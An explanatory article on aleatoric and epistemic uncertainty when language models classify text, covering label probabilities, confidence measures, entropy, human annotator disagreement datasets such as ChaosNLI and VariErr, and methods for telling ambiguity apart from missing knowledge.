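# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in text classification by language models, and what misplaced confidence does to trust

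## How language models label text, and two reasons they can be unsure

In text classification, aleatoric uncertainty is doubt about the right label that remains however much the classifier learns, because the text supports more than one answer. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt or error that more knowledge would remove. Statisticians and engineers drew this distinction long before language models existed. It matters for these models because people now use them to label large numbers of texts, and a label looks the same whether the model had good grounds for it or none.

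Classifying a text means giving it one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or relevant or irrelevant to a medical review. Conventional methods learn the task from many texts that people have already labelled. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues, can do it with few labelled examples or none. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* that the model instead needs labels whose meaning is clear, or criteria that can be written in ordinary language.

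### From prompt to label distribution

Those criteria go into the prompt, the input text that holds the instructions and the item to classify. Much of a prompt usually comes from a codebook, the written definitions and rules that tell annotators how to assign labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses dialogues in which students tell a chatbot their study goals for the week. Its rubric scores how specific a goal is, from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the day, the tutorial and the five assigned articles scores 2. Prompts for larger schemes are longer. The fullest prompt in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) contains 30 category definitions, the preceding passage, a line on the source, eight demonstrations (labelled examples), the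 passage itself and a reminder to write the name of the label.

The model handles this prompt as it handles any other text. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next:

$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $t_i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Fang and colleagues compare this step to logistic regression, except that the model works out thousands of predictors itself and chooses among all possible tokens instead of two classes. They caution that the output is the most likely continuation, which may not be the correct label.

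Suppose a model has to label the hotel review "The room was fine, and breakfast was better than I expected" as positive, neutral or negative. If it scores those label words 4, 3 and 2 (invented numbers), the exponentials of the scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 7.4. If the exponentials of all other tokens' scores add up to 17.9, the total is 100.

| Next token | Score | Probability among all tokens | Probability among the labels |
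|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| neutral | 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| negative | 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| all others | – | 0.18 | – |

The last column is the label distribution, the probability the model gives each possible label for one text. It comes from dividing each of the three label probabilities by their sum, 0.82. The other 0.18 belonged to tokens such as "The" or "Mixed", which the model might have used to start a sentence instead of giving a label. Before normalising, Proboszcz and Cichosz also add up the probabilities of variants of the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". If a label takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define this product as the sequence probability in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

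Normalising the label probabilities can change how well calibrated a model appears. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and how often the answers are right, for five small open models across five datasets and five prompt wordings. Switching from raw to normalised probabilities changed the error by 0.149 on average. For one model on a sentiment task, it fell from 0.891 to 0.066. The method also assumes that the label is the first thing the model writes. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for reasoning first on a multiple-choice science test but still scored the first character, mean accuracy appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.14. The scoring was at fault, since accuracy returned to 0.81 when they had the model add one letter after the words "Final answer".

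Many users never see a distribution because they keep only the top label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues for keeping all the probabilities when the labels will be used in a later statistical analysis. Without the probabilities, the hotel review's "positive" at 0.67 looks identical to a "positive" at 0.99.

### Three ways to read confidence

Confidence is the probability a model gives that its label is right. Users can read it from the token probability, which is 0.67 in the hotel example. They can also give the model the same prompt many times and count how often the most common label comes back, or ask the model how sure it is, which produces stated confidence such as "90% sure". Token probabilities are not always available. According to Proboszcz and Cichosz, writing in March 2026, GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series to offer them through the company's programming interface.

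The three readings can disagree for the same text. Repeated answers vary only when the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its output, is above zero. Every score is divided by the temperature before the softmax. With the same scores, a model restricted to the three labels would call the hotel review positive in 67% of a long run of answers at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5, and 100% at 0. Stated confidence is even less closely tied to the scores, because the model predicts the number as a string of tokens and nothing in the calculation forces it to match 0.67.

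Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared different measures of confidence in five Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated (0.086, where 1 would be an identical ranking) with agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe of the models' internal activations. Even two ways of asking for confidence, as a score from 0 to 100 and as a choice among five verbal grades, produced responses that correlated at only 0.126. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were not classification.

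Karmakar and Chatterjee's results suggest that difficulty plays a part. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence for the same items. On easier tasks, such as classifying sentiment and news topics, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. Under one wording of the sentiment task, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies, so there was rarely a number to compare.

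Researchers have not settled which of the three signals is best. Proboszcz and Cichosz tested classification on 15 sets of medical abstracts and found that token probabilities separated relevant from irrelevant articles better than the models' own written scores from 0 to 5. On 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found stated confidence much better than agreement at telling right answers from wrong ones, while Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation: which signal looks better can depend on the measure used to compare them, even for identical answers. A classifier's user has reason to start with token probabilities where they are available, though one study of small and mid-size models is weak evidence for a general rule.

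### Entropy

Confidence concerns one label. Liu and colleagues separate it from uncertainty, which concerns the whole distribution and does not depend on which label the model picks. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. For an even split between two labels, each term contributes 0.5 × 1, and the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two labels allow. For a 95/5 split the terms are 0.95 × 0.074 and 0.05 × 4.32, which add up to 0.29 bits. When one label has all the probability, entropy is 0. The hotel review comes to 1.20 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three labels.

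Two distributions can have the same confidence in the top label but different entropy. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, only two labels have any probability, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, all three labels remain possible, and the entropy rises to 1.37 bits.

Entropy is a common measure of the total uncertainty in a prediction. It depends only on the predicted probabilities, so an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, whatever caused the split.

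### Ambiguous texts and missing knowledge

The remark "Great, another meeting" could come from a pleased colleague or a weary one, so a model given only those words cannot be sure whether to label it positive or negative. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) notes that human readers, too, often struggle to recognise sarcasm in a remark on its own. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016), a survey, describes a study in which annotators of Reddit comments often asked for more of the conversation, and some changed their labels after seeing it. With the text, context and instructions held fixed, this uncertainty is aleatoric, because further training on sarcasm would not show what this writer meant. The rest of the conversation might settle the label, but adding it would change the input.

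Unfamiliar slang poses a different problem. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. They took 160 tweets containing ambiguous words such as "smack" and "blues", half of them about opioids, and replaced each ambiguous word with the name of a Pokémon character. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had classified the original tweets with 90% to 100% accuracy, but their accuracy on the altered tweets averaged 78%. They found only 59% of the altered opioid tweets, though 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. The surrounding sentence often revealed the meaning. When it didn't, the uncertainty was epistemic, because the models lacked a fact about usage that a glossary could have supplied.

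People have gaps of this kind too. In another part of the study, the human annotator marked a tweet that mentioned "actavis" as unrelated to opioids, and all four models disagreed. Actavis once made a codeine cough syrup, and Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the models were probably right. The annotator's lack of knowledge did not make the tweet itself more ambiguous. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) makes the same distinction for sentiment, between ambiguous language and the limits of the model's knowledge.

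"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) trace the terms from two historical views of probability, as a stable frequency and as a degree of belief, through risk modelling in the 1990s to machine learning in the 2010s. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies Press review of earthquake-hazard methods, uses a coin toss to show how easily one kind of uncertainty becomes the other. Uncertainty about the result is aleatoric before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed unseen. This is one reason researchers still dispute the boundary between the two.

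Whether a text is clear and whether a model has the knowledge to read it are separate matters, so there are four cases.

| | Model has the knowledge it needs | Model lacks knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear text** | Little doubt, and the label is usually right | Epistemic uncertainty: the probabilities may be spread out, or concentrated on a wrong label |
| **Ambiguous text** | Aleatoric uncertainty: the probabilities are split because the text supports several labels | Both kinds: the split may be in the wrong proportions, or one label may take nearly everything |

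A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore still give a confident answer. The softmax produces probabilities whatever the model has learned, and most of the probability can go to a familiar reading of the text. Slang words often have a familiar meaning too. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) searched a slang dictionary's entries for queer slang and had to discard 1,833 of 3,184 sentences because the word had an unrelated meaning, as "bear" and "tea" often did. A model that has learned only the animal and the drink can interpret a sentence using those meanings without detecting that it lacks the slang one. Carpenter and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as "not opioid-related", so their figures cannot show how often this happened with the Pokémon names.

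Asking the model about its confidence may not expose the gap. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave the wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then rated itself "100% confident". Repeating the question can fail too. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, one model made nine errors and the other made eight. Three further answers all matched the original wrong answer in four of the first model's errors and two of the second's, so the entropy of those answers would have been zero.

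## When the text itself is ambiguous

Suppose 100 people label the remark "Great, another meeting", and 51 choose negative while 49 choose positive. A project that keeps only the majority label records "negative", just as it would if all 100 had chosen negative.

The votes are an estimate of the annotator distribution, the share of a pool of human annotators who would choose each label for one text. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, write the estimate as

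$$\hat{\pi}_k(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_j = k]$$

where $a_j$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to text $x$. The sum counts how many of the $m$ annotators chose label $k$, and the majority label is the one with the largest share.

Aleatoric uncertainty describes this distribution. Even with complete information about the language and the annotators as a group, a model might be unable to predict which label the next annotator will choose. The best label distribution it could give is 51/49. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the pool's distribution and treats a correct prediction of an even split as free of error. Collecting more labels improves the estimate of the split but does not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty.

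A few votes give a poor estimate of how a whole pool of annotators would label a text. If 60% of the pool would choose one of two labels, that label still loses a vote among five random members about 32% of the time. Even with 100 votes, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so a 51/49 result shows that the pool is divided but not which label has the majority. The distribution may also change with a different pool or different instructions.

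### A hundred labels per text

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Some items come from SNLI and MNLI, two standard English datasets for natural language inference. In this task, annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). ChaosNLI includes SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five labels matched the majority. It also includes the whole development set of αNLI, where annotators choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

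Low agreement can come from careless workers as well as ambiguous text, so Nie and colleagues could not use it to identify bad work. Instead, they tested workers on easy items, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. Workers had to get five of these right to enter and then score at least 75% in a training round. About a tenth of the later items were hidden checks of the same kind, and workers who fell below 75% or missed four in a row lost access.

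| Source of items | Items | Original labels per item | Majority label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% |

The SNLI and MNLI rates are high partly because the researchers picked items with narrow majorities. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI one, each about 10,000 items. These are minimum figures, since most of the other items kept their old labels without a new vote.

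In one SNLI item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the dataset recorded entailment. When 100 new annotators labeled the item, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. In another item, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was also three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. The original votes made the two items look equally doubtful, but the new annotators were evenly divided only on the parachute item.

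### Why votes split

Annotators can disagree even when the text is not ambiguous. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sort the causes into ten categories under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, underspecified guidelines and annotator behaviour. The review *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a scheme for offensive language that also includes missing information and sloppy annotation. Together, these schemes suggest five causes worth distinguishing in a labelling project.

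| Cause | Example | Is the text ambiguous? | What could change the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several readings of the words | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" | Yes | Rewording the sentence |
| Missing context | "Great, another meeting" | Yes, as it stands | The rest of the conversation |
| Vague codebook | "Read two articles this week", when the rule says only that a goal must be "specific" | No, but the rule is | A clearer rule |
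| Different standards | "You're being ridiculous", which only some annotators find offensive | No, everyone understands it | A different pool |
| Mistakes | An annotator overlooks the word "not" | No | A second look |

The bird and the "ridiculous" remark are examples from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which treats labelling as a measurement with several sources of variation. Annotators disagree even about clear text when the codebook is vague or their standards differ. Further learning cannot remove that disagreement while the instructions stay the same, so it is aleatoric too. But a project that mistakes a vague rule for ambiguous language will not fix the rule. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes one way to look for such rules. On 825 expert-labelled utterances, the majority label of three models from different companies was less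 accurate where the models disagreed more, so the experts knew where to check. The disagreement showed which cases were difficult, but the experts still had to find out why.

Annotators' mistakes are harder to classify. Lail counts annotators' random noise as aleatoric uncertainty because it, too, makes the next recorded vote unpredictable. That is reasonable for predicting recorded votes, but someone studying how people understand a text would rather exclude mistakes. The same applies to gaps in an annotator's knowledge, such as not knowing that Actavis made a cough syrup. Because votes mix all these causes, *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in the sentences themselves.

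### Separating mistakes from real variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) let annotators identify their own mistakes. Four annotators (computational linguistics students and the paper's first author) labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

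One premise was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. On second reading, the annotators who chose entailment and contradiction each rejected their own reason, which left only neutral. But two other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction, so a rule based on colleagues' judgements would have kept that label.

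Of the 500 items, 188 (37.6%) had at least one label that was an error by this definition. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and keeping only labels that colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the annotators' own corrections. Mistakes were common, but removing them still left a good deal of disagreement. Nie and colleagues had chosen the set these items came from for its low agreement, so we can infer little about how common mistakes or disagreement are in ordinary texts.

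Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data. On ambiguous items, the odds that an annotator disagreed with the consensus were about nine times higher than on other items, while the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. If the disagreements had mostly been slips, annotators should also have rejected their own labels more often. The nine-fold figure should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers used the pattern of labels itself to decide which items were ambiguous.

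The second round takes each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first. Treating rare labels as mistakes would be quicker, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues' results suggest this would discard many valid readings. Of the 100 labels with the least support among ChaosNLI's annotators, only 35 were errors by the study's definition. GPT-4, which could read the written reasons, found 46 errors in its 100 most suspect labels, and the judgements of the other three annotators found 47. A random selection of 100 would have found about 15. The definition is also imperfect, because an annotator can give up a defensible label after reading a more persuasive reason, or stand by a wrong one.

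### One label or the whole distribution

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to errors. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. A single ground truth suits a question such as whether an image contains a bird much better than it suits questions about toxicity or word meaning, where Plank argues that the spread of labels is information. When researchers discard that information, the dataset contains one answer for each item, the model learns to give one answer, and the test penalises any other. Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels, at least for part of their data, but acknowledges that evidence for training directly on such labels was still scarce in language tasks.

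The older practice is to settle on one gold label. Researchers may take a majority vote, use a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is, or ask annotators to discuss their reasons and agree (adjudication). Such statistical models estimate a hidden true label, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes from the distribution of votes.

Adjudication is reasonable when the answer does not depend on the annotators. If nine people have never heard of Actavis and one knows the brand, a 9-to-1 vote on whether a tweet concerns opioids mostly reflects how many of them know the brand. Raw votes also include mistakes. In the VariErr data, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were no longer supported by any of the people who chose them, and a model trained on the uncorrected votes would learn those too. Many users of a classifier, such as content moderators,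 also have to make one decision per text, however the annotators voted.

Chew and colleagues propose a way to choose between assuming a single true label and keeping annotators' individual views. Annotators judge one another's labels, and a statistical model estimates where the differences in acceptance come from. If acceptance varies mainly between items, some items are hard and a single truth is a fair assumption. If it varies mainly between annotators, or between pairs who consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning, the project should keep the individual views. Most tasks probably fall in between. Publishing the votes is the safer default because they can't be recovered from a majority label, which anyone can compute from the published votes. The project can add an adjudicated label where the question has a definite answer.

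### Can models predict the split?

Models agree less with people on texts that people themselves label differently, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found across 14 political science studies. In 2020, Nie and colleagues tested BERT and similar models they had trained on ordinary single labels. Accuracy on the majority label fell from about 90% where annotators agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. On the MNLI items, the models' probabilities were no closer to the distribution of human votes than an even three-way split would have been.

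Training on the votes themselves helps. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One of the two tasks was to predict the distribution of labels for each text. The organisers compared the entries with random guesses and with always guessing the most frequent distribution in the training data.

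| Dataset | Distance measure | Best system | Constant guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Paraphrase, −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| VariErr NLI | Manhattan, adapted for multiple labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

A distance of 0 is a perfect match. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares, so predicting 70/30 for an even split scores 0.4. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the labels are on a rating scale. For irony, the best system was off by about 21 percentage points on the share of annotators who chose "ironic", compared with 26 for the constant guess. Some of that error was unavoidable because irony items had only about five votes on average. With five votes, even a perfect prediction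 for an evenly divided pool of annotators would have a Manhattan distance of about 0.375.

The gains were much larger on the paraphrase and VariErr NLI datasets. The same four annotators had labelled every item in them, and the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which most labelling projects do not have. In the competition's other task, systems had to predict each annotator's own label. On irony, the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most frequent label. The top three systems overall predicted individual labels first and derived the distribution from them. The winner was a language model that saw examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Those examples helped it a lot, while demographic details barely helped. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition did not test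 how well the systems would predict new people's labels.

Most projects have no such record of votes and would have to ask a model directly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 60 set-ups, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on five yes-or-no datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The prompts included the original annotation guidelines and told the models to consider possible disagreement. In half the set-ups, the researchers asked the model what share of annotators would say yes. In the other half, they asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers.

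Asking a model what share of people would choose each label gave a distribution closer to people's actual labels than asking it to label the text repeatedly in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen texts. Repeated labeling was better at finding the majority label, but a model asked ten times can give the same answer every time, even when people are evenly divided.

The stated shares were still not very accurate. Ni and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, where 1 would be perfect. The best result was 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for chatbot preferences. They also tested 200 texts per dataset on which the minority cast between a third and half of the votes. For these texts, answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The models were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and set-up. They were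 not told that the researchers had selected divided texts, but detecting such texts was part of the task.

Reasoning had mixed effects. Ordinary chat models usually did better on the divided texts when they reasoned step by step. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, did worse on those texts than their ordinary counterparts in most comparisons. Longer reasoning did not reliably help them. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which an R1 model and an ordinary one diverged. In 85% of them, the R1 model's reasoning treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model's response took into account differences in people's backgrounds. Small models that the researchers trained on thousands of human votes beat the best large model on most datasets, though not on preferences in the random sample or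 on the most divided hate-speech posts.

Newer models still predict human disagreement poorly. In August 2026, Lail asked GPT-5.6 to predict the votes on the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. It put roughly 24 of every 100 votes on the wrong label. Its predictions were about three times as far from the human votes as two random halves of those votes were from each other. Its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not track the size of its errors. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation between the entropy of models' answers and that of human votes on emotion labels. For now, a project that needs to know which texts divide people should collect several human labels for at least a sample of its texts.

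## When the model lacks knowledge, and how to tell this from ambiguity

A tweet full of unfamiliar slang and the remark "Great, another meeting" can both leave a model evenly split between two labels. Improving the labels therefore requires finding out what, if anything, the model is missing.

### Four gaps in a classifier's knowledge

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, name three typical sources of epistemic uncertainty in language models: specialised technical subjects, events after the end of training, and prompts unlike the training data. Their remedies are more training data, fine-tuning on texts from the target field, and retrieval (fetching relevant documents and putting them in the prompt). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds well-chosen demonstrations to these remedies. A classifier can also lack knowledge of what a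 label means, because a codebook may define it differently from ordinary usage.

| Gap | Example | What could close it | What would probably not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar vocabulary or subject | "Smack" for heroin | A glossary, retrieval, fine-tuning, a stronger model | More labelled texts without the word |
| Events after training | A joke about last week's election | Retrieval of recent news, a newer model | A larger model with the same cut-off date |
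| Unusual definition of a label | A codebook that counts silent vigils as "riots" | Demonstrations labelled under that definition | The definition alone |
| Inputs unlike the training data | A classifier tuned on product reviews, then used on court records | Labelled court records | More product reviews |

Label names can also contain unfamiliar words. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) compares two versions of a text classifier, one of them retrained on several wordings of each label. The retrained version did better on unfamiliar label names made of real words. On office slang, a kind of wording absent from its training, its accuracy was 16.6 percentage points higher with five labels to choose from. With eighteen labels the gain was 5 points, and it disappeared when the researchers left out one label that the retrained version chose much more often. There was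 no gain on abbreviations and codes, which is unsurprising because a code such as "C7" can't be interpreted without its codebook.

An unusual definition is harder to handle, because the model already has a meaning for the word. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tests this directly on three political datasets. The researchers moved every definition in the codebook to a different label name, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that follows the codebook should then label reports of rallies "march".

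| Dataset | Mistral-7B: new definition | Mistral-7B: old meaning | Llama-3.3-70B: new definition | Llama-3.3-70B: old meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither scheme. The figures for the larger model come from only 200 documents per dataset and one rearrangement, compared with 1,000 documents and ten rearrangements for Mistral, but size alone did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning on the original human labels made the old meanings more persistent. Across two small models and three datasets, it raised agreement with the old labels by 5 to 29 points and changed how often the models used the new definitions by no more than 4 points.

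Demonstrations helped most. Under the new definitions, Mistral's weighted F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was about 0.02 when the prompt included similar texts with their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when the researchers relabelled those texts to match the new definitions. Much of this improvement may come from copying the labels in the prompt. In tests with the ordinary definitions, giving each text the most common label among the similar texts retrieved for it, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement from demonstrations on two of the datasets.

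Swapping every definition is an extreme test, since real codebooks usually move the boundary of a label instead of replacing its meaning. Still, the models mostly failed to apply definitions that were in the prompt, which casts doubt on the idea that supplying the missing information removes epistemic uncertainty.

For inputs unlike the training data, the source of new data can matter more than the amount. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple construction, adapted here to text. Suppose a classifier learns from one forum where nobody uses the word "blues". It then has to label posts from a second forum, where the word always means pills or always means music, with equal probability. The uncertainty about its meaning is 1 bit. One labelled post from the second forum that uses the word would reduce this to 0, but a million more posts from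 the first forum would not change it.

Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more data of the same kind and a part that shrinks only with data from elsewhere. More data of the same kind also helps little with rare cases. If one post in 10,000 contains the crucial word, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 90% chance of missing it, so the project should search for posts with that word instead of labelling more at random.

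### Comparing a small model with a larger one

The most direct way to detect missing knowledge is to supply it and see whether the label changes, but that requires guessing what is missing. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, avoid this guess by comparing a small model with a much larger one. They count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model is confident, and as aleatoric if both are uncertain. This assumes that larger models have learned more, so uncertainty that persists in them is more likely to come from the text.

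They applied the test to the next token in ordinary prose rather than to labels. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks a fact. Even a well-informed model should be uncertain after "Vänern is", because many continuations are good.

The main small model was LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and the larger models were its 30-billion and 65-billion-parameter counterparts. The researchers used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised them. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, then divided them into those for which the large model's entropy was close to zero and those for which it was in the same range. They balanced the two groups and made sure the preceding token gave no clue to a token's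 group. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the small model's internal activations as input, to predict the group.

| Text | LLaMA 7B against 30B | LLaMA 7B against 65B | Pythia 1.4B against 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

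The scores are AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "epistemic" token above a random "aleatoric" one, so guessing would score 0.5. The small LLaMA model's own entropy scored only 0.54 on Wikipedia. The probes were trained only on Wikipedia, so their results on other text suggest that the activations contain fairly general information about whether a continuation is knowable. But the selection of tokens made the task easier than it would be in practice. When the researchers put back the tokens on which the large model was moderately unsure, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to about 75%.

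Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They placed one of the small model's candidate answers in the prompt, as though it came from an earlier document, and repeated the original prompt after it. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy the answer, and a model facing an open-ended sentence to ignore it. The method separated the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, but was close to chance for the Pythia models.

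The comparison can fail because the large model may also lack the relevant knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the test labels any gap the two models share as "aleatoric". Memorised text causes the opposite error, because a large model can have low entropy on an open-ended sentence it has seen before. The test also depends only on the large model's entropy, so it counts a confident mistake as knowledge. The researchers tried to build a check from questions known to have either one correct answer or many, but could not make the set varied enough.

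Comparing a small model with a larger one can also mislead, because a large model can be confident about texts that divide people, as GPT-5.6 was on ChaosNLI. If a small model hesitated over the parachute sentence, whose labels were evenly divided, and a larger model was confident, we would wrongly attribute the hesitation to ignorance. When the small model is confidently wrong, it shows no uncertainty to classify. The larger model's confidence is reasonable evidence of a gap in the small model's knowledge only if the larger model's labels prove correct on a sample that several people have labelled, and its doubt is weaker evidence that a text is ambiguous.

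### Three hard cases

Suppose the message before "Great, another meeting" was "They've replaced the summer party with a budget review." Most readers who saw that message would label the remark negative. If a system is given only the remark, the uncertainty about its label counts as aleatoric. But a system that can open the thread can remove that uncertainty, which seems to make it epistemic.

In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe the same puzzle for chatbots that can ask follow-up questions. The conversation so far leaves some doubt that no training would remove, but the user's next reply may remove it. They cite an engineering argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) that such uncertainty is epistemic until the system stops asking questions and aleatoric after that, though it can become epistemic again if the system finds another question to ask.

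One way to tell a gap in a classifier's knowledge from ambiguity in the text is to ask whether the missing information would help with other texts. A glossary entry for "smack" helps with every tweet that contains the word, so the model could have learned it in advance. The thread around an ambiguous remark helps only with that remark. The test is imperfect because some facts fall in between, such as the fact that a particular writer is nearly always sarcastic. It does explain why retrieval can either fill a gap in the model's knowledge, as a dictionary entry does, or complete the input, as the thread does.

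A vague codebook raises a different problem, because a clearer rule can bring people to agree on whether a goal such as "Read two articles this week" is "specific". *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes codebooks as measurement rules that set the boundaries between labels, and on that view the new rule is a new measurement of the same text. Rewriting the rule can also leave epistemic uncertainty in place. Once the rule requires students to name the articles, people may all agree that this goal falls short, while a model that still relies on its earlier sense of "specific" is uncertain or gets it wrong.

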